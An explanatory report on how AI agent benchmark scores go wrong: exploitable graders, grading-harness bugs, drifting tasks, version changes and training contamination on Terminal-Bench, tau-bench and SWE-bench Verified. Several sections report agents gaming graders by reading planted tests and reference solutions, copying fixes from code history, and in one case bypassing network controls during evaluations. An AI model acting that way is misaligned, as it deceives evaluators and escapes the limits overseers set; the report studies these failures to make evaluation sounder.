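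On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where a solver agent checked the fixes, the success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39 to 17 percent, and that of documented attacks fell from 50 to 39 percent. The pass rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76 to 65 percent, so the fixes replaced some false passes with false fails. For a few tasks, no grader would be good enough. In one, the agent must erase a file by overwriting it several times, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

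### Exploitable and exploited

Wang and colleagues built attacks on purpose, and Zhong and colleagues told their models to cheat. Their results show which exploits the graders allow, but not that any company obtained a published score this way. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a scan lists the opportunities for exploits, but only transcripts of actual runs show which ones agents took. Wang and colleagues reply that reviewing transcripts catches a flaw only after an agent has exploited it, and that the detectors used for this are unreliable. A benchmark operator needs both scans and transcript reviews because they provide different information.

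Luo and colleagues used judging models to review 3,810 passing transcripts from five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the transcript showed a specific bypass, the agent's intent to use it and its relevance to the grade. Among the passed tasks they compared on Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a confirmed violation on 1.3 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra on none. BenchJack had exploited nearly every task in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, so exploitable tasks were far more common than confirmed violations.

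On SWE-bench Pro, the rates were much higher and very unequal:

| Model | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

Most of these agents had copied reference solutions from the code's history and did not tamper with the grader. The runs also differed in how much of that history and the internet the agent could access, so Luo and colleagues do not treat the rates as properties of the models. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, warns that cheating may become more common if more capable models get better at finding ways to cheat. The rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 fits that warning, but the results for the two newest models do not.

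*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured the tendency more directly by putting the reference solution and the tests in a folder inside each of 89 Terminal-Bench environments and logging every access. With no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files on 34.5 percent of tasks and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 47.7 percent. With a general warning against exploiting weaknesses, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 15.9 percent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose to 59.8 percent. Not every access was deceptive; in one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

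A model's gaming rate also depends on the test. Among four models that Roth and colleagues compared, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but gamed least on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description. One therefore can't correct a model's scores by subtracting a single gaming rate. Agents can also go well beyond reading a file. Houlamy and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluations bypassed network controls while searching for material related to their tasks.

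Sometimes the developer cheats, rather than the model. Under Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, a trial scores zero if the model games the task, but the maintainers remove the whole submission if the submitter altered the benchmark or gave the agent task-specific information. In one case, the developer had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program. Zhong and colleagues note that no fix to a grader can prevent this.

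### How unequal gaming changes a ranking

Gaming raises an agent's false-pass rate, so it can reverse a ranking just as unequal grading errors can. Suppose a share h of all tasks is exploitable, spread evenly, and the agent exploits a share u of those it cannot solve. If the grader makes no other errors, the false-pass rate is hu, and for a true solve rate p

expected score = p + (1 − p)hu

Suppose agent A solves 60 percent of tasks and never games the grader, while agent B solves 50 percent and games the grader on 30 percent of the rest. If every task is exploitable, B scores 65 percent and beats A. If only 16 percent of tasks are exploitable and B fails to solve half of those, gaming can add at most 8 points to its score, which leaves it behind A. An audit that finds every exploitable task therefore gives an upper limit on how much gaming can inflate a score.

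The share of passes that involved gaming can overstate how much gaming raised a score, because agents also game tasks they could have solved. Luo and colleagues compared Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks that Fable 5 had passed, 36 of them with a violation. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49, including 12 of those 36, so gaming probably raised Fable 5's score. But Fable 5.1 passed the other 24, at least 20 of them without a confirmed violation, so subtracting all 36 from Fable 5's total would probably overcorrect.

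### Repairing the boundary

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of a clean grading environment alone. For 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, they copied the agent's output files to a separate container and ran the grader there. They then added repair rounds with a hacker and a fixer. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attack trials that succeeded and the share of its honest trials that passed.

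| Trials by Claude Opus 5 | Original grader | Clean environment | Clean environment and repair rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with hints from public reports | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the grader's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The clean environment stopped most of the publicly documented attacks without rejecting more honest work. But it barely hindered an attacker who could read the grader's code, and that attacker still succeeded in most trials after the repair rounds.

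The agent can still influence grading in a clean environment, because its files have to be copied there. The first version of a task about Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, copied the agent's whole working folder, including test files that could replace the real ones. The repaired version copied only the file the agent had to fix and took the tests from a trusted copy. The evaluation harness should likewise restore settings, tools and everything else that is not part of the requested work.

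The agent's code can still misreport its own results, so Houlamy and colleagues separate running the tests from judging them. In one DeepSWE task, the agent extends a small programming language so that it can pick out every second letter of a text. Their system, SplitBench, sends the input "abcdef" to the container that runs the agent's code, receives the output and compares it with "ace" in a separate, trusted program. The expected answer never enters the container, so even code that takes over the container cannot mark a test as passed. Each test or group of related tests gets a new container, so files left by one cannot affect the next.

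Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE to this design, at a median cost of about 10 dollars each. SplitBench's grades matched those of the original graders on 98.7 percent of agents' attempts. It rejected 75 percent of attacks by agents that could read the grading code but not the answers. Most of the successful attacks exploited weak tests carried over from the original tasks, which separation cannot fix.

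Benchmark developers can find some of these weaknesses by attacking the grader before release, but they need to attack it again after each repair. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task where a repair blocked the recorded route to a hidden test, so replaying the old exploit failed. However, a second readable copy of the test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts found it. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have adopted an earlier version of the hacker-fixer loop to audit their tasks. Their versioning rules now call for regrading earlier trials when they change a grader to remove an exploit.

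## Grading code that fails silently, and scores from different versions

Even with an accurate, well-protected grader, a benchmark score can be wrong if the evaluation harness doesn't run the grader or stores its results incorrectly. Neither error causes a crash. Ungraded trials usually count as failures, and the resulting pass rate looks like any other.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The best-documented errors of this kind come from Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project intended to make agent evaluation more rigorous. HAL runs many agents in one evaluation harness and publishes their accuracy, cost and transcripts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 trials with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The paper also compares scaffolds built for one benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold, the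 Generalist, and concludes that general-purpose scaffolds are substantially less accurate. The specialised scaffold won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published computational research, and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

HAL's results on the airline tasks of tau-bench seemed to fit this pattern. Nine models ran in both the Generalist scaffold and Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for tau-bench. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and lower with eight of the nine models. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) traced this gap to the grading code.

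tau-bench grades a trial only when the conversation formally ends. That happens when the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human employee, or when the simulated customer replies with an agreed stop marker. The Generalist runs its own loop until it has finished, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The customer usually doesn't answer with the stop marker, so the grader never checks the database and the harness stores a zero. The grader had run on 98 percent of Tool-Calling's trials but on only 51 percent of the Generalist's.

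Liu recovered the missing grades by replaying the agents' recorded actions in a copy of the environment and applying the benchmark's own grading rule, without running any model. The Generalist's pass rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which turned the 13-point gap into a tie. The table gives the pass rates for each model. Tool-Calling's rates in the table are also re-graded, which changed none of them by more than 2.5 points.

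| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, every trial graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

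The Generalist ties overall but still trails with seven of the nine models, by three points or less in five cases and by 11 points with o3. Its leads with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash offset these deficits. Each of its scores comes from one or two runs, or 40 to 82 trials. With 41 independent trials and a pass rate near 40 percent, the standard error is about 8 points, so most of the remaining gaps could be due to chance.

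Most of the gain also comes from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. Any trial on these tasks passes if it leaves the database unchanged, so a pass is weak evidence of skill, although the same rule applies to both scaffolds. Tasks that require a change to the database are more informative. On those, the Generalist's score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and the agent itself had made the required change in each of the 23 previously ungraded trials that now pass. The corrected scores are still affected by faults in the benchmark itself. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 tasks.

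Excluding the ungraded trials would also have been wrong. If the grader ran on 51 percent of trials for these 41 tasks too, the Generalist's pass rate among graded trials was about 0.30/0.51, or 59 percent, well above the corrected 43 percent. Trials that ended as expected succeeded more often, so they were not a fair sample of all trials.

Liu's correction removes the evidence that a general-purpose scaffold loses much accuracy on the airline tasks. It does not affect the comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench Verified, which Liu did not re-grade.

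### Doubled costs and misattributed actions

HAL also reports the cost of each run, and many of these figures were twice the true amount. When a scaffold calls a model through a wrapper program, HAL's logging library creates one record for the wrapper's call and a second, nested record for the call to the model's provider, both with the same response and token count. The code that computed the cost added up every record, so it counted these calls twice.

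Liu found that the reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. The error depended on the scaffold and the provider, so it distorted the agents' relative costs and changed which ones looked like good value. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten runs with the simplest scaffold had correct costs, while most runs with the other two scaffolds were listed at about twice their true cost. HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page listed a run with Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 when the true cost was $74.99. Both are plausible prices for fifty tasks, so readers had no reason to suspect an error.

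Another error put the grader's actions into the agents' records. tau-bench's environment keeps a list of every action it executes. To work out the correct final state, the grader resets the database and runs the reference solution in the same environment, which adds those actions to the list. HAL then saved the whole list as the agent's actions. The grader's actions appear in 68 percent of the 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the list contains the complete reference solution even though the agent never used a tool.

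This error didn't change any scores, but it can mislead researchers who study the records or train models on them. Cutting off the end of each list is not enough to remove the grader's actions, because they are sometimes in the middle. Liu's first analysis looked for them only at the end, so it missed 73 Generalist trials and had to be corrected.

### Grading old trials again

When a benchmark's developers correct a grader, they can apply the new version to saved trials instead of running the agents again. τ²-bench has a command for this. Liu tested the command on public results with several versions of the grader and found that re-grading can introduce new errors.

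The re-grade of the banking tasks is a good model for others. The developers announced that release 1.0.1 would change the scores and published the results from before and after the change. The correction reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

Release 1.0.0 substantially changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The developers listed the fixes but didn't warn that old and new scores were no longer comparable. When Liu re-graded 800 older trials, 77 results changed, some in each direction. Models' scores shifted by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places. Such fixes are routine. Sierra, the company behind tau-bench, merged users' fixes into the existing task sets when it released τ³-Bench, so the same name may refer to different grading rules at different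 times.

The telecom tasks produced the largest error. Some agents work in a "solo" mode, and re-grading their trials requires the tools that normally belong to the customer. The command detected solo mode by checking for one agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with another name, so the command rebuilt the environment without those tools. Every replayed call to those tools failed, but the command only issued warnings and still printed a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. A file from the agent with the recognised name kept its original score, which confirms the cause.

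### The maintainers' response

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. Within five weeks, HAL's maintainers had reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard explaining that some costs are too high, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, and that the action lists include the reference solution. As of 3 November, the maintainers had not recalculated the costs or corrected the archived records. The developers of tau-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports.

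This was a quick response, and HAL had made the audit possible by publishing its transcripts. But the notices can't reach people who had already copied a score or downloaded the records.

Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards, because each one arose from an interaction between parts that were reasonable on their own. Grading a conversation when it ends is sensible, for example, but a new scaffold may end conversations in a way the benchmark's developers did not foresee. Liu infers this from how the software works, and examined only two leaderboards. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, add some evidence from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from 29 benchmarks. Two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 of the 34 tasks reviewed. One made the grader run the agent's program twice.

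### Tasks that change after release

A task can change without anyone editing it if it depends on a live website or on software from the internet. OSWorld includes 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, and many of their graders check for particular elements in a web page's code. By 2025, changes to the websites had broken 13 of the 46. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the measured pass rate on the Chrome tasks by 28 points for UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld.

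XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) gives the developers' account of problems with OSWorld's tasks. One website removed the export function that a task asked agents to use, and a car-rental site began asking visitors to prove they were human. Booking tasks became impossible as their dates passed or places closed. The developers had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before release, but about ten people then needed two months to deal with some 300 reported problems.

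When OSWorld's maintainers updated the benchmark, they changed the graders rather than the task descriptions where they could. But they kept the updated tasks in the same place as the old ones, and asked users to compare new results only with other new results. Epoch AI found that the maintainers had changed another 10 percent of the task instructions since then, and that about 10 percent of tasks still rely on live data. Some of the rise in OSWorld scores may therefore come from repairs to the benchmark.

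Reference answers can also go out of date. *WebFovea* (2026) tested a web agent on 100 public tasks from WebRetriever, a benchmark that uses live websites. In 13 tasks, the reference answer no longer matched the website or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 20 years instead of 100. Sixteen websites were also unreachable from the researchers' network, though they might have worked elsewhere.

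Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when a benchmark is released. This makes results repeatable, but a frozen copy is less realistic than the live web. If a benchmark must use live websites, *WebFovea* suggests saving a dated screenshot with each reference answer, so evaluators can tell an outdated answer from an agent's mistake.

### The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had gone through human review, model-assisted checks and exploit testing before its release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues audited the benchmark with language-model agents that collected the evidence, proposed a diagnosis and tested possible repairs, while the maintainers made the final decisions. They found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks and released the repaired set as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Some tasks had more than one fault:

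| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 16 | The tests required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions never mentioned this |
| The task changed after release | 12 | Part of the environment no longer built properly, so the grader had nothing to compare the agent's work with |
| Unsuitable environment or resources | 8 | The reference solution, the grader or an agent reached the memory or disk limit |

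The largest gains came from tasks whose graders had rejected valid work. On one task, which asks for a program that runs in both C and Python, the average pass rate rose from 5 to 80 percent. Five tasks rose from at most 15 percent to more than 50 percent and accounted for about 63 percent of the total change. Some repairs lowered scores. In the task with the broken environment, the old grader had accepted work that the new one rejects, and the pass rate fell from 53 to 37 percent.

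The repairs also involved judgment calls. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had already released its own repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. Both versions correct the same 11 tasks in which the instructions and tests disagreed, but they make the same repair in only four. Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the tests check, which can give away part of the solution. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Because the repairs differ, scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

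The model-based audit was useful for finding suspicious tasks but not for deciding which ones to repair. It flagged 71 percent of the tasks that the maintainers changed, and they changed 57 percent of the tasks it flagged. Both figures may be too high, because the audit had helped to produce the list of repairs. Drift was easier to detect because it broke the reference solution in every case, so maintainers can find it by running the reference solutions regularly.

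### What a stable ranking leaves open

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The largest gain Terminal-Bench (2026) reported was 12.1 points, for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, which also rose three places. The overall ranking changed little. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.958 (95 percent confidence interval 0.881 to 0.979).

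When there are no ties, the coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Suppose that among 19 agents the first and second swap places, then the third and fourth, and so on down to the eighteenth. Σd² is then 18 and ρ is 0.984, which is higher than the measured value even though nine pairs of neighbours have changed order. A high correlation mainly shows that strong agents stayed ahead of weak ones. It is also partly a result of overlap, since 61 of the 89 tasks are the same in both versions.

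The old scores therefore still support broad comparisons, such as between one of the best agents and one near the bottom, but not between two neighbours on the leaderboard. The repairs also helped some agents more than others. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, and the two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the new version. Fixing a hard task does little for an agent that can't solve it, so the faulty tasks had probably hidden part of the strongest agents' lead.

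Comparing scores across versions is even riskier. On the line that best fits the 19 agents' scores, 60 percent on version 2.0 corresponds to 64.5 percent on version 2.1, so a new agent that scores 64 percent on the repaired benchmark may be no better than an old one that scored 60 percent on the original.

Stable rankings also don't help a reader who needs the absolute score. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) reports that the best agent on CORE-Bench Hard scored 77.8 percent with automatic grading and 95.5 percent with manual grading. That agent ranks first either way, but HAL's team declared the benchmark solved after correcting the grading errors. Someone relying on the automatic score would have thought that the best agent still failed more than a fifth of the tasks.

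Other corrections have changed rankings more. When Yu and colleagues added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, the leading agent fell to fifth place. Grading all the trials on HAL's airline tasks reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings among 27 runs. The Terminal-Bench result is reassuring about one set of repairs, but other benchmarks still need to be checked.

### Version numbers that say what to do with old results

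Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has used a three-part version number that tells users which earlier results they can keep. The numbering follows a convention from software development:

| Part that increases | Changes that require it | What happens to earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | New tasks, corrected prompts, or changes to the agent's data, tools or resources | Run the agents again |
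| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Changes to the grader, such as relaxing an overly strict test, blocking an exploit or adjusting a judging model | Grade the saved trials again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, repairs to an unreliable reference solution, or fixing the version of an outside dependency | Keep the results |

The rule depends on whether a change could have affected what the agent did. A clearer prompt or more memory might have led the agent to take different steps, so the saved trial can't show how it would have done. A change to the grader doesn't alter the agent's work, so the new grader can assess the saved trial if the evaluation harness kept everything the grader needs.

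Version 4.0 needed a new major version number because it changed the time, processors and memory available to agents. It also repaired 19 tasks and removed 8. Two of the removed tasks no longer distinguished between models, because every model in the latest generation had solved them in all five attempts, and two others had public solutions. Under the same rule, the update from 2.0 to 2.1 would have been a major version, because it changed instructions and resource limits.

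Pinning a dependency's version leaves old results valid only if the earlier trials ran with that version or one that behaves the same way. If the dependency had already changed, some agents on the leaderboard may have faced a different task. Re-grading old trials is also safe only if someone checks the re-grading, as the telecom example from τ²-bench shows.

### Inexpensive checks

Liu proposes several checks that need only a few lines of code each and no changes to the tasks:

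- Report the share of trials that reached the grader next to each pass rate, and count the ungraded ones separately. A result of 30 percent passed and 51 percent graded would have shown at once that something was wrong with the Generalist's score.
- Compute costs from the top-level record of each model call. The harness should also print the total over all records divided by the total over top-level records, because a ratio of exactly 2 is a clear sign of double counting.
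- Label every logged action with its author, whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader. The grader should run the reference solution in a separate environment or write its actions to a separate list.
- Store the version of the grader and the task data with every score. After a re-grade, publish the changes for each task, and stop the process if too many replayed tool calls return something different from the original run.

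The last check would have caught the telecom error, in which the replayed calls to the customer's tools all failed. Liu also recommends adding a machine-readable file of known errors to each archive of transcripts, so that corrections stay with the data.

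## Benchmark answers learned in training

An agent can also pass a task because its model saw the answer during training. The grader correctly accepts the patch, but the pass is weaker evidence that the agent could fix an unfamiliar bug. This training contamination is hard to measure because AI companies rarely disclose their training data.

### How fixes get into training data

Models are especially likely to have trained on the answers to benchmarks built from past bug fixes, because those answers were public before the benchmark existed. Companies train coding models on copies of public repositories. They prefer recent copies so that the models know current software, and these copies usually still contain fixes made years ago. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that The Stack v2, a large public training dataset that ends in September 2023, contains all 12 repositories behind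 SWE-bench Verified and 78.9 percent of the benchmark's reference solutions.

A copy of the code contains the repaired lines but not the problem they solved, while other public material connects the two. Issue threads link to the code changes that resolved them, release notes describe what changed, and SWE-bench's own files, public since late 2023, pair each issue with its fix and tests.

### What OpenAI's probes recovered

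OpenAI also looked for contamination in its February 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified. The first sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5 knew the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests, and had 15 turns to try different prompts. One judging model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published:

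- GPT-5.2, given a task ID and part of the issue's title, named the file and method that a Django fix had changed and reproduced the two lines it added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method behind an Astropy issue, and quoted a code comment and the four lines below it that the fix had removed.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task ID, described the issue and reproduced the fix to a username check, including the line numbers.

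Replies this specific are strong evidence that the models had seen the fixes, but they don't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published examples without saying how many tasks were contaminated. GPT-5.2's recalled patch would probably have failed, because it put the right lines too early, before the code that looks for a username under another field name. People who log in with an email address, for example, could therefore be locked out.

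Agents can also fail tasks whose answers their models have probably seen. Wu and colleagues studied 30 such tasks that the ten best submissions to SWE-bench Verified consistently failed. In 16 of them, the agents had looked for the bug in the wrong place. OpenAI argues that exposure still raises scores, because it gives models details that the tests require but the issue leaves out. The edit_only case supports this, but one case can't show how large the effect is.

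In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) used a recall probe to estimate how many tasks are affected. They gave models the code just before each fix and asked them to continue it. The share of tasks with at least one exact match ranged from 11.7 percent for o3-mini to 31.6 percent for Claude 4 Opus. Some fixes are short enough to guess, and the researchers ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no rate for unseen code to compare with.

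In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each issue to a model piece by piece while experts checked its responses for details it had not been given. Every model showed signs of leakage in more than 65 percent of tasks. This includes cases where a model only named an affected file or function, which it might have inferred from knowing the project. For more than 18 percent of tasks, the models recalled parts of the patch or the tests.

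A model that fails a recall probe may still be contaminated. Wu and colleagues point out that it may have memorized the idea behind a fix but write the fix differently.

### Locating the bug from the issue alone

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could name the file that needed fixing using only the issue text and the project's name. In the paper's chart, OpenAI's o3 was right for 76 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, 69 percent of other SWE-bench tasks, 59 percent of newer issues from the same projects, and 55 percent of issues from seven other popular Python projects. (The abstract gives a maximum of 53 percent for the last group.) Some issues mention the file, but when the researchers excluded issues containing file paths or import statements, o3 still scored 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 47 percent on the seven other projects.

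The drop on newer issues suggests that models remember particular tasks as well as the projects' general layout. But developers selected the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which should also make the right file easier to name. The right file may also be harder to name in the outside projects if they are organised less predictably. Even a model that knows where Django keeps its login code may not have memorised a fix to that code.

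### Scores with exposed tasks removed

A more direct test compares a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. SWE-bench Verified is poorly suited to this test because most of its fixes predate 2023. Wu and colleagues instead looked for older fixes that had disappeared from the code before the cutoff.

They first tested whether a model had trained on a repository. They asked it to complete snippets that recur in the repository and end in a rare word that the context doesn't give away. If a model guesses correctly at rate P₀ on repositories it has never seen, the probability of getting at least k of n snippets right by luck is

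p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

A small p is evidence that the repository was in the model's training data, and every closed model tested had a small p for every repository. The study then removed the tasks whose fix, or an equivalent, was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. On open models with known training data, the full method wrongly flagged about 9 percent of clean SWE-bench Verified tasks.

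The table shows the best submission for each of six models. The last column is recalculated from the paper's counts to give each difficulty level the weight it has in the full benchmark.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks | Remaining tasks, original difficulty mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32.8% | 25.0% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% | 26.4% | 28.6% |
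| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |

The adjustment matters because the remaining tasks are harder. For Doubao-Seed-Code, 14 percent of the remaining tasks would take a developer one to four hours, compared with 8 percent of the full benchmark. The adjustment reduces its drop from 4.1 points to 1.2, and GPT-4's from 9.5 to 7.4. The remaining tasks may also be unusual in other ways, since developers later removed or rewrote the code that fixed them.

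The ten best submissions lost over 20 percent of their pass rate on the one-to-four-hour tasks, and Wu and colleagues conclude from this that models rely more on memory for harder bugs. But each submission had at most 25 of those tasks left, so a single task changes the rate by at least 4 points. Their finding that newer models lose less is better supported, at least for the oldest and newest models in the table.

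### Why contamination distorts comparisons

In the table, contamination raises some models' scores more than others', which distorts the gaps between models. DeepSeek-V3 leads Qwen2.5-Coder by 9.2 points on the full benchmark but by only 1.4 points on the remaining tasks, or 0.9 after the difficulty adjustment. The true gap is uncertain because each model's score on the remaining tasks has a standard error of almost 4 points and the submissions used different scaffolds. Even so, the full-benchmark scores give readers too much confidence that DeepSeek-V3 is better.

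Contamination does not always change the ranking of submissions. The ten best submissions that Wu and colleagues examined kept their positions, apart from ties, after the exposed tasks were removed. Seven of the ten used Claude 4 models, which probably had similar exposure. The ranking is more likely to change when the models come from different companies or have different training cutoffs.

### Rewritten tasks

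Chen and colleagues tried to make familiar tasks unfamiliar. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug, then checked that the software still behaved the same way and still had the bug. All the models ran in mini-SWE-agent. Their pass rates fell by different amounts:

| Model | Original tasks | Rewritten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
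| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini swapped ranks, although both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. For the three models tested on all 500 tasks, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue made little difference.

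New names may also make code harder to understand. Django's QuerySet, for example, could become LedgerSuite, which describes its purpose less well. As a control, the researchers rewrote 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model's pass rate stayed at 17.27 percent. But it solved only 19 tasks, so a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been fewer than five tasks, which could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

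The number of actions is more convincing evidence. Rewriting made GPT-5.4-mini take 76 percent more actions on the old tasks but only 8 percent more on the new ones, as one would expect if it had been relying on familiar names. Still, the size of a model's drop in score does not reliably show how much it was exposed to the tasks in training. DeepSeek-v4-Flash more than doubled its number of actions, and its smaller drop may come from searching more thoroughly.

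### Fresh tasks and the problem of difficulty

SWE-rebench avoids old tasks by continually collecting new GitHub issues. It compares each issue's date with each model's release date and marks results that may be contaminated. It runs every model five times in the same simple scaffold, and lists products such as Claude Code separately for reference.

The latest results on SWE-rebench's leaderboard, last updated in April 2026, cover 57 tasks from February. Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 65.3 percent, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4 and GLM-5 with 62.8. The leaderboard reports a standard error of 0.66 points for Opus 4.6, but this covers only variation between runs. With 57 tasks, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 6 points, so these results don't show which of the three models is best.

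*SWE-rebench* (2025) compares results on its benchmark with those on SWE-bench Verified and suggests that contamination may have inflated some models' scores. A lower score on new tasks doesn't prove this, because the new tasks may be harder or more often broken. The paper warns that scores on its benchmark may be lower because the tasks are collected automatically, with no guarantee that each one is solvable.

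Chen and colleagues' results show how large this confound can be. In the same scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3 percent on the new tasks, a gap of almost 30 points. Memory probably accounts for less than half of that gap, and other differences between the two sets for the rest, because the model still scored 35.6 percent on the rewritten Verified tasks. Memory could account for more if the model still benefited a lot from it after the rewriting.

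Scores also vary between sets of fresh tasks. On SWE-rebench's January tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.8 percent and Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9. On the February tasks, they scored 57.4 and 58.5. By then, SWE-rebench had removed its 80-step limit and added function names to some task descriptions, so the rise may come from these changes, easier tasks or both.

Comparing two models' drops from an old benchmark to a new one is more informative than looking at one model's drop. Suppose model A falls from 78 percent to 50, a drop of 28 points, and model B falls from 74 to 52, a drop of 22. If the new tasks are harder by the same amount for both, A gained 6 points more than B from exposure to the old benchmark in training. This doesn't show how much either model gained in total, and harder tasks may not affect both equally. A model trained before either benchmark became public would be a useful control,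 because exposure could not explain its drop.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a canary string, a unique piece of text in the benchmark's files that lets AI companies find those files and exclude them from training data. OpenAI recommends canary strings and password-protected files. Both protect only the benchmark's own copy of the answers, since the original repositories, issue threads and release notes remain public. Canary strings also work only if companies filter their training data for them.

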